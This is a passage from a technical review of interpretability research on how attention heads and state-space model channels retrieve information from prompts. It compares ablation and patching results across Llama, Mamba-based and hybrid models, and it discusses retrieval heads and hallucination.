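The two mechanisms could exist in the same model. A content gatherer reads only the last tokens of an option, so earlier components must already have collected the option's meaning at those tokens. A head like L16H22 could do that, although Lieberum and colleagues didn't look for one.

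The distinction leads to different predictions for path patching. Changing what L17H24's query reads from L16H22 should have little effect, unlike the corresponding patch in Chinchilla, because L16H22 acts at the line breaks. Changing what L17H24's keys or values read from L16H22 at those positions should have a large effect. If changing the query's input had a large effect instead, Llama's mechanism would be closer to Chinchilla's than Bick and colleagues' description implies.

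### The complete model can lose either head

The complete Llama-3.1-8B depends much less on this one pair. In the earlier test on lists of 20 key-value pairs, removing L16H22 lowered accuracy by 9.6 points, and removing L17H24 lowered it by 23.6. This suggests that L17H24 can also use information from other sources, such as other heads that write to the line breaks. If it relied on L16H22 for everything it copied, removing L16H22 would lower accuracy at least as much as removing L17H24. Removing L17H24 also lowered accuracy more as the lists grew longer.

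The later head also has substitutes, including L17H27 in the same layer, which Bick and colleagues name as a second effective Aggregate Head. In the four-way test on the short model, they switched off L17H27 along with the other 30 heads in that layer. They also removed layers 18 to 31, which might contain other heads that read the options, or components that compensate for a missing head. The test results therefore show what the pair can do but overstate how much the complete model needs it.

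Bick and colleagues disabled sets of 10, 20 and 30 retrieval heads, all of which they call Gather-and-Aggregate heads, to see how many the complete model can lose. In a 2026 follow-up, they explain that they detect such heads by ablating each one separately and measuring the loss of accuracy. This identifies heads that matter for retrieval, but it doesn't show which of them gather, which aggregate or which work in pairs.

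The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy, in percent, on several benchmarks. GSM8K consists of school-level maths problems, and SWDE tests whether a model can extract facts from web pages.

| Heads disabled | MMLU | GSM8K | SWDE | Six knowledge benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.1 | 27.3 | 90.8 | 68.5 |
| 10 | 61.9 | 21.7 | 87.3 | 67.1 |
| 20 | 38.1 | 9.4 | 79.5 | 64.8 |
| 30 | 38.7 | 7.8 | 74.0 | 64.4 |

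Disabling the first 10 heads lowers MMLU accuracy by 6.2 points. Disabling the next 10 lowers it by another 23.8, and disabling the last 10 makes almost no difference. Twenty heads are only about 2% of the model's 1,024, so the ability is concentrated in a small share of the heads, though not in a single pair. Even with all 30 disabled, accuracy stays almost 14 points above chance.

Redundant heads that all contribute equally could produce this uneven decline, because accuracy changes only when a wrong letter's logit exceeds the right one's. Measuring the logits as well would show whether this happens in Llama-3.1-8B.

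A smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, shows a similar pattern. Its MMLU accuracy falls from 60.3% to 53.1% with 10 heads disabled and to 32.2% with 20, while its average on the six knowledge benchmarks falls by less than 2 points. The result isn't specific to one model, though both models come from the same family.

### Tasks other than MMLU

If these heads retrieve information in general, disabling them should affect tasks with no answer letters. GSM8K is a reasonable test because the model must reuse numbers from the problem and from its own earlier steps. With 20 heads disabled, Llama-3.1-8B loses about two-thirds of its accuracy on GSM8K but only about a twentieth on the knowledge benchmarks. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, its score falls from 45.1% to 29.2%.

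The damage may be less specific than these comparisons suggest. Solving a maths problem often requires many correct steps, so small losses accumulate. If each solution took ten independent steps, a model that got 88% of the steps right would solve about 28% of the problems, and one that got 79% right would solve about 9%. Mild damage to any ability used at every step could therefore produce a fall like the one on GSM8K, while scores on a benchmark that only compares the likelihoods of short answers would barely change.

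The damage appears to be somewhat broader. On LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, which usually depends on the wider context. With 20 heads disabled, Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity on LAMBADA doubles from 3.4 to 6.8. On a typical passage, the model's probability for the right word falls from about 29% to about 15%. This is still consistent with a retrieval problem, since the wider context helps to predict the word, but the effect clearly isn't limited to lists and lettered options.

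ARC-Challenge provides a closer comparison because Bick and colleagues tested the same questions in two formats. The regular format compares the likelihoods of the possible answers. The chat format presents the question as a conversation, and the model must generate the correct answer exactly.

| Heads disabled | ARC-Challenge, chat | ARC-Challenge, regular |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.3% | 54.9% |
| 10 | 77.1% | 51.6% |
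| 20 | 49.3% | 47.3% |
| 30 | 53.6% | 47.9% |

With 20 heads disabled, Llama-3.1-8B loses 35 points in the chat format and 7.6 in the regular one. Llama-3.2-3B loses 26.8 and 3.5. Both formats require the same knowledge, so lost knowledge alone can't explain the difference. Bick and colleagues attribute it to retrieval, because the chat format spreads the relevant information across the conversation.

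This is the most convincing evidence that the heads matter outside MMLU, but the formats also differ in how the answers are scored. In the chat format, a model that knows the answer but phrases it incorrectly gets no credit, which can't happen in the regular format. Some of the 35 points could come from badly formed answers. Counting those separately would give a better estimate of how many of the points are due to retrieval.

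The SWDE results fit less well with the idea that a small set of heads handles retrieval in general. Extracting a fact from a web page is plainly retrieval, yet with 20 heads disabled, the model's accuracy falls only from 90.8% to 79.5%. On MMLU, disabling the same number of heads removes about 70% of the model's lead over chance. Other heads may be able to copy text from a page, perhaps as induction heads continue a repeated sequence, but not to match an answer option to its letter.

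The degree of concentration may also depend on the exact prompt. Bick and colleagues suspect that the model relies on a few dedicated heads when the key-value prompt ends without a space and on more heads when it ends with one. Without the space, the answer is unnaturally joined to the preceding word, as in "is84". If they are right, the prompts that make single heads easiest to find are also less typical of ordinary text, and a ranking based on them will overstate how much the model normally depends on those heads.

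## The same division of labour in recurrent and hybrid models

Bick and colleagues report that Gather-and-Aggregate also appears in state-space models (SSMs), which have no attention. An SSM processes its prompt one token at a time and keeps only a fixed-size summary, called the state, so it can't return to the third line of the list when a question about "scallops" arrives. If SSMs still divide retrieval into the same two steps, the division probably comes from the task and not from attention.

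The evidence for this division of labour is weaker in SSMs than in Llama-3.1-8B. It is stronger in hybrid models, where attention usually performs the final lookup and recurrent layers can do some of the preparation.

### How an SSM layer mixes positions

Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, describe an SSM layer with two equations:

h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t

y_t = C_tᵀ h_t

Here x_t is one number from the vector at position t, and the state h_t holds N numbers. A_t controls how much of the old state survives, B_t how the layer writes the new input into the state, and C_t how it reads the state to produce the output y_t. In Mamba, a widely used family of SSMs, these depend on the current token. Substituting each state into the next gives, for the third token,

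y_3 = C_3ᵀB_3 x_3 + C_3ᵀA_3B_2 x_2 + C_3ᵀA_3A_2B_1 x_1

Each output is therefore a weighted sum of the current and earlier inputs. The weight that position j gives to position i is

M_ji = C_jᵀ A_j … A_{i+1} B_i

These weights form a matrix over positions, as attention weights do. C_j acts like a query, B_i like a key and x_i like a value. Unlike attention, an SSM has no softmax, so its weights can be negative and needn't sum to 1. The A terms usually shrink a token's weight as more tokens follow it.

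This matrix gives an SSM something comparable to heads, which Bick and colleagues call mixing heads. In Mamba-2, a head is a group of channels, typically 64 or 128, that share one matrix. In the original Mamba, every channel has its own matrix, so a "head" is a single channel. *LaTIM* (2025) describes a 370-million-parameter model with 48 layers of 1,024 channels, which has about 49,000 matrices for each prompt. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) compared such matrices in a small Mamba model with the attention patterns of a similar-sized transformer and found they looked alike.

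An SSM doesn't normally compute the matrix, but researchers can calculate it to see where a head reads. Ablation is simpler, since they only need to set the head's output to zero.

### Why a fixed-size state blurs a lookup

Suppose a head has a state of three numbers and must store the four-line list. Give the lines the four tetrahedron corners from the Chinchilla example as keys, and let the query match the third line. The dot products are 3 for the third line and −1 for each of the others. Attention turns these scores into a 95% share for the third line. An SSM without decay uses them directly:

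output = 3 × third value − first value − second value − fourth value

Half of the total absolute weight falls on the wrong lines. Better keys can't fix this for all four questions. A perfect lookup would need a weight of 1 on the right line and 0 on the others, so the weights for the four questions would form a 4 × 4 identity matrix, which has rank 4. Dao and Gu prove that any block of an SSM's matrix on or below the diagonal has rank at most N, here 3. A fourth number in the state would solve the problem for this list, but not for a longer one. Attention scores have a similar rank limit before the softmax, but the exponentials remove it.

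Decay creates a second difficulty. In Mamba-2, A_t is a single number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's whole state. If A_t is 0.95 at every token, only 13% of a line's signal remains after 40 tokens. A value closer to 1 preserves the line longer but also preserves everything else in that state.

Bick and colleagues' visualisations of two SSMs show this kind of blurring. Gather heads read beyond the boundaries of an answer option, and Aggregate heads read neighbouring tokens along with the line breaks. Later layers can still recover the right answer from a blurred signal, so the rank limit makes retrieval harder but not impossible.

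### Removing the heads from two SSMs

Bick and colleagues repeated the four-way ablation test on Llamba-8B and Falcon-Mamba-7B. Llamba is a Mamba-2 model distilled from Llama-3.1-8B, meaning it was trained to imitate that model. Falcon-Mamba uses the original Mamba design and was trained from scratch. As with Llama, the researchers pruned each model's later layers and switched off everything in the last two remaining mixing layers except the selected heads.

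They kept one Gather head and two Aggregate heads in Llamba, and four channels of each kind in Falcon-Mamba. The table shows MMLU accuracy in percent, and its last column gives the interaction between the two removals in percentage points.

| Model | Both kept | Gather removed | Aggregate removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.32 | 24.36 | 25.59 | 25.56 | 41.93 |
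| Llamba-8B | 58.92 | 42.17 | 38.02 | 29.82 | 8.55 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 52.26 | 35.91 | 39.39 | 24.98 | 1.94 |

Bick and colleagues say that removing either group reduces accuracy to near random, but this is true only of Llama. Llamba still scores 38% to 42%, so each of its groups is useful without the other.

In Falcon-Mamba, the losses are almost additive, as they would be if the heads were independent. Removing the Gather channels lowers the MMLU score by 16.35 points and removing the Aggregate channels lowers it by 12.87, for a sum of 29.22. Removing both lowers it by 27.28. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so the interaction has a standard error of roughly 0.8 points if the four scores are treated as independent samples. Llamba's interaction is clearly above zero, while Falcon-Mamba's is close to zero.

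The floor at chance accuracy can't explain the small interaction. If accuracy could have fallen below chance when both groups were removed, the joint loss would have been larger and the interaction even smaller. However, some of the eight channels could work in series while others back each other up, and these effects could cancel out.

With all the Aggregate channels off, the Gather channels raise Falcon-Mamba's accuracy from 24.98% to 39.39%, which the two-step account doesn't predict. No later layer is left to carry information from the line breaks to the end of the prompt, so this gain must come from what the Gather channels write at the final position. They therefore perform part of the later head's function. Llamba's Gather head has a similar but smaller effect, of 8.2 points.

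Bick and colleagues also ran the masking test, which forces information through the line breaks, on both SSMs. They again report a match with the unmodified models but give no figures. The pruned Falcon-Mamba had only 86% of the full model's score, so the match can't have been exact for that model unless masking raised its score. Exact figures would be useful because the mask should block whatever the Gather channels contribute at the final position.

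Llamba shows the clearer interaction, but it is less informative about SSMs in general because it may have inherited the arrangement from its teacher. Its critical heads are in layers 16 and 17, the same layers as in Llama. Falcon-Mamba is the better test of whether SSMs develop the mechanism independently, and its result is weaker.

### Many weak heads, or the wrong heads

Bick and colleagues argue that SSMs spread retrieval over more heads because each head is weaker. Part of their evidence is that disabling the 30 heads that rank highest on the key-value task lowers Llamba-8B's MMLU accuracy only from 60.7% to 58.1%, whereas Llama-3.1-8B loses almost 30 points.

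But none of the three heads from Llamba's four-way test is among the 50 highest-ranked heads on the key-value task, so disabling the top 30 left all three intact. The small loss may mean that the ranking missed the heads the model uses for MMLU, not that the model has many substitutes. The smaller Llamba-3B declines abruptly rather than gradually, losing 9.9 points when the first ten heads are disabled and only 1.4 more when the next twenty are.

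They also point out that Llama needs one Aggregate head, Llamba two and Falcon-Mamba four. But a Llama head outputs 128 numbers at each position, while four Falcon-Mamba channels together output four. By that measure, the pruned Falcon-Mamba's last step is more concentrated than Llama's, although the model is less accurate.

### Do SSMs use one layer or two?

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, initially seem to contradict Bick and colleagues. They trained small models on sequences such as A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, where the right continuation is 3. They corrupted the first C, which made the continuation impossible to infer, and restored the original activation at one position just before the second layer. If this recovers the right answer, the first layer has put the information about C at that position.

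The table gives the average probability of the right answer, in percent, for the largest models on sequences with 32 pairs. Based is a recurrent design that alternates short convolutions with a simplified form of attention.

| Model | Intact | Corrupted | Restored at the paired number | Restored at the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
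| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |

In the transformer, the first layer attaches C to the 3 beside it, and the second layer uses the attached C to find the 3, as an induction head would. In Mamba, the information reaches the question by the end of the first layer. Arora and colleagues call this direct retrieval.

Bick and colleagues replied that models with up to three layers, trained on synthetic data, may learn different mechanisms from large models trained on ordinary text. Their reply is reasonable, but it doesn't show which mechanism the large models use.

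In the current version of their paper, Arora and colleagues narrow the disagreement by examining the inside of Mamba's layer. Before the state update, Mamba applies a short convolution, which mixes each position with the three before it. Without the convolution, Mamba fails to learn the task. In nine of the ten trained models that performed well enough to analyse, the first layer's convolution moved information about each letter to the next letter. At F, for example, the model has access to both C and 3. The state update then does the lookup, so both steps happen in one layer.

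Arora and colleagues count this as a form of induction. It also resembles Gather-and-Aggregate, because the information collects at the first token after the pair, much as a Gather Head collects a line of the list at the line break.

Arora and colleagues found a two-layer version in a task where related items can be any distance apart, as in "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by". Mamba models without the convolution still learned this task, and restoring the activation at the answer's position recovered most of their performance. Arora and colleagues suggest this may explain the mechanism Bick and colleagues found in SSMs trained on natural language.

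The two groups now largely agree that SSMs first join related items and then look them up, but they still disagree about whether large SSMs need two layers to do it. Falcon-Mamba's Gather channels help even when the next layer is off, which suggests that some of the lookup happens in one layer. This could be tested directly with Arora and colleagues' method, by corrupting an answer option and then restoring Falcon-Mamba's activations between the two critical layers at that option's line break.

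### Attention as the later head

Zamba2-7B is a hybrid model with about six Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer. Bick and colleagues disabled nine of its attention heads, but only at the final position. The heads could still move information between earlier positions, and the researchers left all the recurrent layers intact. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while the average on the six knowledge benchmarks stayed at about 70%.

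This is good evidence that Zamba2 relies on attention for the final lookup, but it doesn't show whether attention heads, recurrent layers or both prepare the information. The choice of heads also matters. In a separate experiment, MMLU accuracy was 36.2% after disabling 60 heads ranked by the key-value task, slightly higher than after disabling the nine heads chosen for MMLU.

Conversely, Bick and colleagues also added attention to an SSM. They trained each layer of a Llamba-8B model separately to reproduce the output of the corresponding Llama layer, then assembled the layers without training them together. The assembled model scored 64% on the knowledge benchmarks, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, where Llama scored 67%.

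They then swapped the original Llama layers back in, one at a time. Most swaps made little difference or reduced accuracy, but restoring layer 17 raised it to 50%. Restoring only L17H24, the Aggregate Head from the Llama experiments, raised accuracy to 44%, and adding L17H27 brought it to 50%, the same as restoring all 32 heads in the layer.

Restoring layer 16, which contains Llama's Gather Head, gave no comparable improvement, possibly because the recurrent layer had already learned to gather well enough. Gathering usually covers the few tokens of one line, while the later lookup must choose between lines further apart, which is harder with a decaying state.

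The fully trained Llamba-8B scores 60.7% on MMLU without any attention, so this experiment doesn't show that an SSM can't learn the later step. The starting score is only 33% because the model loses accuracy when each layer learns alone, and much of that loss is in the later heads.

### Removing attention from hybrids

Zani, Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Contextual Sparsity as a Tool for Mechanistic Understanding of Retrieval*, turned off attention heads in the hybrid model RecurrentGemma-2B and tested it on needle-in-a-haystack prompts, which hide one relevant sentence in a long irrelevant text. With all ten heads off, the model never retrieved the sentence. With two left on, it performed almost as well as normal.

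Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, extended the test to RecurrentGemma-9B and Jamba-Mini-1.6. Accuracy again fell to zero without attention, and repeating the text and question didn't help. They also tested keeping only the heads with the most concentrated attention, measured by entropy. In Jamba, keeping 5 of the 32 heads preserved nearly perfect retrieval and lowered the MMLU score by about 6 points, while removing all of them lowered it by about 42. They scored each head separately, so the experiment doesn't test whether any work in pairs.

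Their results for RecurrentGemma-2B provide some evidence about the two steps. They restricted attention separately while the model processed the prompt and while it generated the answer. Hiding the relevant sentence from attention only during generation lowered accuracy from 50.3% to 3.7%. When they switched attention off during prompt processing but left it on during generation, accuracy was 68.8%.

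The recurrent layers can therefore prepare the prompt well enough for attention to search it later. Zeng and colleagues' finding that a recurrent block supplies an attention layer's query in Qwen3.5-9B fits this division of labour. However, when the model could look back at only the relevant sentence while writing, accuracy fell from 85.7% with normal attention during reading to 17.0% without it. All these prompts used the same hidden sentence and question, and the intact model succeeded only half the time, so the exact figures may not apply to other prompts.

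Michalak and Abreu conclude that retrieval in these hybrids depends exclusively on attention. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) provide newer evidence from Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1 in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*. They ran each model on a prompt, then kept either the keys and values that its attention layers had stored or the state of its recurrent layers. The models retained 64% to 98% of their accuracy on exact retrieval with only the keys and values, and none of it with only the recurrent state.

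Afendulev and colleagues also combined the keys and values from one prompt with the recurrent state from another. The model took its answer from the first prompt and its output language from the second. The recurrent state still holds some information about content, but less exactly. When the models had only this state, they accepted words that were not in the prompt but were related to words that were. In a broader comparison on Qwen3.5, *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) found that removing attention harmed retrieval more, while removing the recurrent layers harmed general language modelling more.

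Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) found in *The Key Handoff* that some hybrid models can also retrieve a fact from recurrent memory after their last attention layer, so hybrids in general don't retrieve facts exclusively through attention.

*Probing Hybrid Language Models for In-Context Recall* (2026) trained hybrids with 340 million parameters that differed only in where their attention layers were placed. Placement determined whether the models could recall information from the prompt, but barely changed their scores on standard language-modelling tests. A model can therefore lack a working retrieval mechanism with little effect on those scores.

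### Building a hybrid around ten heads

In 2026, Bick and colleagues used these findings to design smaller hybrids with a method they call retrieval-aware distillation. They ablated each head of a transformer separately and ranked the heads by how much accuracy fell on the key-value task. They kept the highest-ranked heads, replaced the rest with recurrent heads, and trained the new model to reproduce the original's outputs.

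The main experiment used Llama-3.2-1B, which has 512 attention heads. The table shows scores in percent. Coverage is the student's average score on five retrieval-heavy tasks (the four shown and LAMBADA) as a percentage of the original model's average.

| Attention heads kept | Key-value | SWDE | GSM8K | MMLU | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 27.7 | 25.1 | 39.2 | 49.2 |
| 5 | 90.0 | 66.0 | 30.0 | 40.3 | 88.3 |
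| 10 | 99.0 | 71.1 | 34.4 | 42.1 | 95.0 |
| 20 | 99.3 | 72.5 | 34.0 | 43.0 | 95.8 |
| All 512, retrained | 99.4 | 75.3 | 35.8 | 45.0 | 98.2 |
| Original model | 99.3 | 78.6 | 33.1 | 46.0 | 100 |

Ten heads, or 2% of the total, are enough to raise coverage from 49.2% to 95.0%. About 89% of this gain comes from the key-value task and SWDE, the test of extracting facts from web pages. Since Bick and colleagues chose the heads using the key-value task, it is fairer to leave that task out. Coverage then still rises from about 66% to 93%.

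Choosing the right heads makes it possible to keep far fewer of them. When Bick and colleagues instead kept three complete layers (96 heads), coverage ranged from 82.1% to 95.5% depending on which layers they kept. They didn't test ten randomly chosen heads, so it isn't clear how much of the gain depends on the ranking.

### What MMLU needs

The ten heads make much less difference on MMLU, where accuracy rises from 39.2% to 42.1%, closing 43% of the gap to the original model. Results are similar for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, whose key-value accuracy rises from 16% to 100%, while its MMLU accuracy rises only from 51.9% to 55.4%, which also closes 43% of the gap.

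This is hard to reconcile with Bick and colleagues' earlier conclusion that MMLU performance depends mainly on retrieval ability. Without any attention, the Llama-based student does very poorly on the key-value task but keeps about two-thirds of the original's lead over chance on MMLU. Similarly, Llamba-8B scores 60.7% on MMLU, not far below Llama's 68.1%, but only 20.0% on SWDE, where Llama scores 90.8%.

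The most likely explanation is that MMLU requires only a little retrieval. A model has to match one of four nearby options to its letter, which a recurrent state can learn to do. Finding one entry in a long list or web page is much harder. The key-value ranking may also miss heads that matter for MMLU, as it did in Llamba.

The ablations of Llama-3.1-8B are consistent with this. They show that a trained transformer depends on certain heads, but a model trained without those heads can learn another way to do the task. The damage from ablation is therefore weak evidence of how well other architectures could do on MMLU. Questions that contain their own answer, such as the one about the colour of corn, would test how well the attention-free student can match an option to its letter.

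### What a ranking of single heads leaves out

Retrieval-aware distillation ranks heads by removing them one at a time, so it doesn't test whether they work in pairs. The top ten could all be later heads, with recurrent heads learning to do the gathering during training. Accuracy on the ranking task is 6.1% without the highest-ranked head, 15.0% without the tenth, and 16.8% without the twentieth. The scores level off quickly, so the last places in the top ten may depend partly on chance.

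The trained hybrid provides better evidence about pairing. Bick and colleagues ablated each head individually in a version with 20 attention heads and 492 recurrent ones. Accuracy on the key-value task fell below 70% for 11 of the attention heads but only 5 of the recurrent ones. Single ablations therefore suggest that the task depends mostly on attention, but one recurrent head in layer 9 is among the most important heads in the model, since removing it reduces accuracy to 1.6%.

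Retrieval also depends on the recurrent layers' state size. Reducing it from 64 to 8 lowered key-value accuracy from 99.3% to 90.0%, and reducing it to 4 lowered accuracy to 72.6%, even though all 20 attention heads remained.

The recurrent head in layer 9 could be the earlier member of a pair. Removing one of the attention heads in layer 10 reduces accuracy to 2.8%, and that head could be reading what the recurrent head writes. Since removing either head alone already brings accuracy near zero, testing this would require path patching from the recurrent head to the attention head's keys and values.

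## Retrieval heads in long documents

Most research on long prompts starts by identifying single heads that attend to the right words while the model generates its answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) named these "retrieval heads" in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They argued that these heads explain both how a model finds a fact in a long text and why it sometimes invents one.

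### Scoring heads on a hidden sentence

Wu and colleagues used the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which they hid a sentence, the needle, in a long text and asked a question that only the needle could answer. One needle was a recommendation to go to Dolores Park in San Francisco and eat a sandwich there.

Each time the model writes a token, a head gets credit if it meets two conditions. The new token must belong to the needle, and the position that gets most of the head's attention must lie in the needle and hold that same token. The score is

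retrieval score = needle tokens the head copies / all tokens in the needle

Suppose the needle is "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day", each of its ten words is one token, and the model repeats it in full. A head whose attention peaks on the matching word nine times scores 0.9. A head that does this only for "Dolores" and "Park" scores 0.2. A head scores 0 if it always gives 50% of its attention to the first token of the prompt and 45% to the matching word, although it may move a lot of useful information.

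For each model, Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests, which combined three needles, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and ten needle positions. They counted a head as a retrieval head if its average exceeded 0.1. A head could get an average of about 0.1 by copying one needle token in ten in every test, or the whole needle in one test out of ten, so they also recorded how often each head copied at least one token. In a version of Llama 2 7B with an extended context, 12 heads did so in every test.

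Across models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen 1.5 families, 45% to 73% of heads scored 0, and about 3% to 6% scored above 0.1. In the version published in 2025, Wu, Wang and colleagues also report that 0.1% to 0.8% scored above 0.5.

Base models and their fine-tuned versions largely share the same retrieval heads, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.91 between their heads' scores. This holds even when fine-tuning extends the context, so the heads exist before a model learns to handle long texts. The correlations between model families are close to zero, which Wu and colleagues attribute to different training. But the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so the correlations would be low even if two families had equivalent heads.

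### Removing the retrieval heads

Wu and colleagues then ablated, or "masked", the heads. Removing the top 20 from the extended Llama 2 model lowered its needle score to 63.6, compared with 94.7 after removing 20 random heads. With 50 retrieval heads removed, about 5% of the total, every model they tested scored below 50, while removing random heads did much less damage.

The errors changed as Wu and colleagues removed more heads. At first the model left out part of the needle, for instance mentioning the sandwich but not the park. Later it recommended something else entirely, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They concluded that each head holds a small piece of the needle and that the heads partly make up for one another.

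In newer models, too, removing retrieval heads hurts retrieval more than removing random heads. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) reports that removing 87 retrieval heads from OLMo-2 lowered accuracy on the needle test from 100% to 0%. Removing 58 retrieval heads from a Qwen2.5 model lowered it from 100% to 58%. In both models, removing the same number of random heads had no effect.

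Removing 50 or 100 retrieval heads may damage more than retrieval. Wu and colleagues say that the models remain fluent, but one of their examples, with 100 heads removed, ends by calling some sand "a key to D Vixen". *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) found 40 heads above the 0.1 threshold in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Removing more than 60 of the highest-scoring heads made performance on a separate benchmark collapse, and according to the paper, removing too many produces incoherent repetition.

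### What the score can't see

The score counts a head only when it copies a token, so on the four-line list it misses any earlier head that linked "scallops" to "84" or carried "scallops" from the question to the end of the prompt. Removing the retrieval heads would destroy retrieval even if they depended entirely on these earlier heads, so the ablations can't show that they work alone.

The score could even miss both heads in Bick and colleagues' account. Their Aggregate Head attends most to the line break after "84", but the model writes a number, so the head fails the second condition.

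Conversely, a head can score well even if another head found the needle. Once the model has written the needle's first word or two, an induction head can find those words in the text and copy what follows. In the ten-word example, it could copy nine words and score 0.9. Wu and colleagues distinguish their work from research on induction heads by its larger models and different tasks, but their score doesn't separate retrieval heads from induction heads. Scoring only the first token of each answer would help, provided the question and the needle share no wording that an induction head could match.

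A counting task provides some evidence about the earlier steps. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models how many records of a certain kind a long text contained. When Qwen3-8B answered without reasoning first, removing 32 heads that attended broadly to the records changed its counts by 54.5% on average. Removing random heads from the same layers changed them by 4.0%.

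Most of the 32 heads are in layers 22 to 29. To find out when information moves from the records to later positions, Shan and colleagues replaced the records with ordinary text and restored the original activations at those positions, one layer at a time. Restoring the first layer cut the counting error by about half, but restoring any layer after the 23rd cut it by less than 5%, because most of the necessary information had already moved by then. The experiment shows when the transfer happens, but it doesn't identify which components, if any, prepare the records for it.

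### Why the two MMLU results differ

Bick and colleagues object that Wu and colleagues credit single heads with retrieval. This is only partly fair, since Wu and colleagues describe heads that complement each other. But in their description the heads do the same job in parallel, whereas Bick and colleagues describe heads that do two different jobs, one after the other.

The two groups also report very different results on MMLU.

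| | Wu and colleagues | Bick and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Basis for choosing heads | Attention to the copied token in needle tests | Accuracy lost on key-value lists when each head is removed |
| Form of the answer | Direct answer, without reasoning | Letter of the right option |
| Heads removed | 50 or 100 | 10, 20 or 30 |
| Accuracy before | 57.0% | 68.1% |
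| Accuracy after | 54% to 57% | 61.9%, 38.1% or 38.7% |

Wu and colleagues concluded that the model answers such questions mainly from knowledge stored in its MLPs. Bick and colleagues concluded that MMLU depends mainly on retrieval.

The results most likely conflict because the two studies removed different heads. Bick and colleagues describe Wu and colleagues' method of finding heads as similar to their own, but Wu and colleagues rank heads by where they attend, while Bick and colleagues rank them by the damage their removal causes. The needle test also has no lettered options, so a head that reads the line break after an option and writes the option's letter could score 0 on it. Wu and colleagues may therefore have removed 100 heads without touching those that link an answer to its letter. Their result shows that Mistral can answer MMLU questions without the heads that copy needles, but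 it doesn't show that MMLU requires no retrieval.

Failures in a multilingual model support this explanation. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) credits what it calls retrieval-transition heads with turning a model's internal reasoning into words of the target language. With 25 of these heads removed, Qwen2.5 7B correctly calculated an answer of −9 but couldn't find the matching option. The paper reports no such failures after removing the top 25 ordinary retrieval heads. These are individual examples rather than measured rates, but they suggest that copying text and choosing an option depend on partly different heads.

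Another possible explanation is that Mistral spreads option matching over more heads than Llama does. Applying both rankings to the same model, with the same prompts and scoring, would separate the two explanations.

The two groups' results agree more closely when the model reasons step by step. Wu and colleagues found that removing 50 retrieval heads lowered MMLU accuracy from 43.6% to 26.1%, close to chance. On GSM8K maths problems, it lowered accuracy from 45.1% to 22.1%, and removing 100 lowered it to 2.0%. Bick and colleagues also found large losses on GSM8K. However, removing 100 random heads lowered Mistral's GSM8K score to 21.3%, so removing heads at random can also disrupt long chains of reasoning.

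### Whether the same heads cause invented answers

Wu and colleagues also claim that retrieval heads explain hallucination, meaning fluent but invented answers. Besides their ablation results, they report that when an intact model invented an answer, its retrieval heads attended mostly to the first tokens of the prompt, which act as an attention sink.

The ablations show that a model often invents an answer when it loses access to the needle, but not that invented answers normally originate in these heads. Retrieval heads are also inactive during a hallucination partly by definition, because a head gets credit for retrieval only when the model writes a token from the needle. The heads' attention to the first tokens is more informative because it doesn't follow from the definition.

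In *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern in wrong answers. They gave Llama-3.2-3B 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and looked for the heads that attended most to that document while the model answered. The table shows how the highest-scoring head divided its attention.

| Where the head attended | Right answers | Wrong answers |
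|---|---|---|
| Relevant document | 29.0% | 10.6% |
| The other 19 documents | 43.7% | 61.2% |
| First tokens of the prompt | 11.4% | 9.3% |

In the wrong answers, the head attended to the wrong documents rather than to the first tokens. Wu and colleagues also saw such errors and list them separately from hallucinations. The distracting text may explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues used documents that a search system had matched to the question, while a haystack contains nothing that resembles an answer.

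Zhu and colleagues also changed the attention directly. Making the top 20 heads attend more to the relevant document raised accuracy from 59% to 91.6%, while making them attend less to it lowered accuracy to 32%, not far above the 27.6% the model scored without that document. These heads can therefore cause wrong answers. The intervention does more than remove distraction, because the model scored only 84.7% when given the relevant document alone.

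However, a head can attend to the right place and still copy too little from it. *DySCO* tested Qwen3-8B on a task that requires following a path through a list of connections. As the prompt grew to 32,000 tokens, accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, heads chosen for their attention to relevant text still ranked the right connection among the top 5%, but its absolute share of attention declined, as in the earlier example where a longer list diluted the right line's share.

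The multilingual study also complicates Wu and colleagues' claim. It reports hallucinations and incomplete retrieval after removing retrieval-transition heads, even on simple problems, but not after removing the same number of retrieval heads. Bick and colleagues' results don't settle the question, because a fall in accuracy doesn't show whether the model invented an answer, misread the prompt or chose the wrong letter. Retrieval heads can contribute to wrong answers, but the evidence doesn't support treating them as the general cause of hallucination.

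### Measuring attention from the question

Newer scores try to find heads that Wu and colleagues' definition misses. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, measure attention from the question to the relevant document:

score = (1 / number of question tokens) × sum of the attention from each question token to the relevant document

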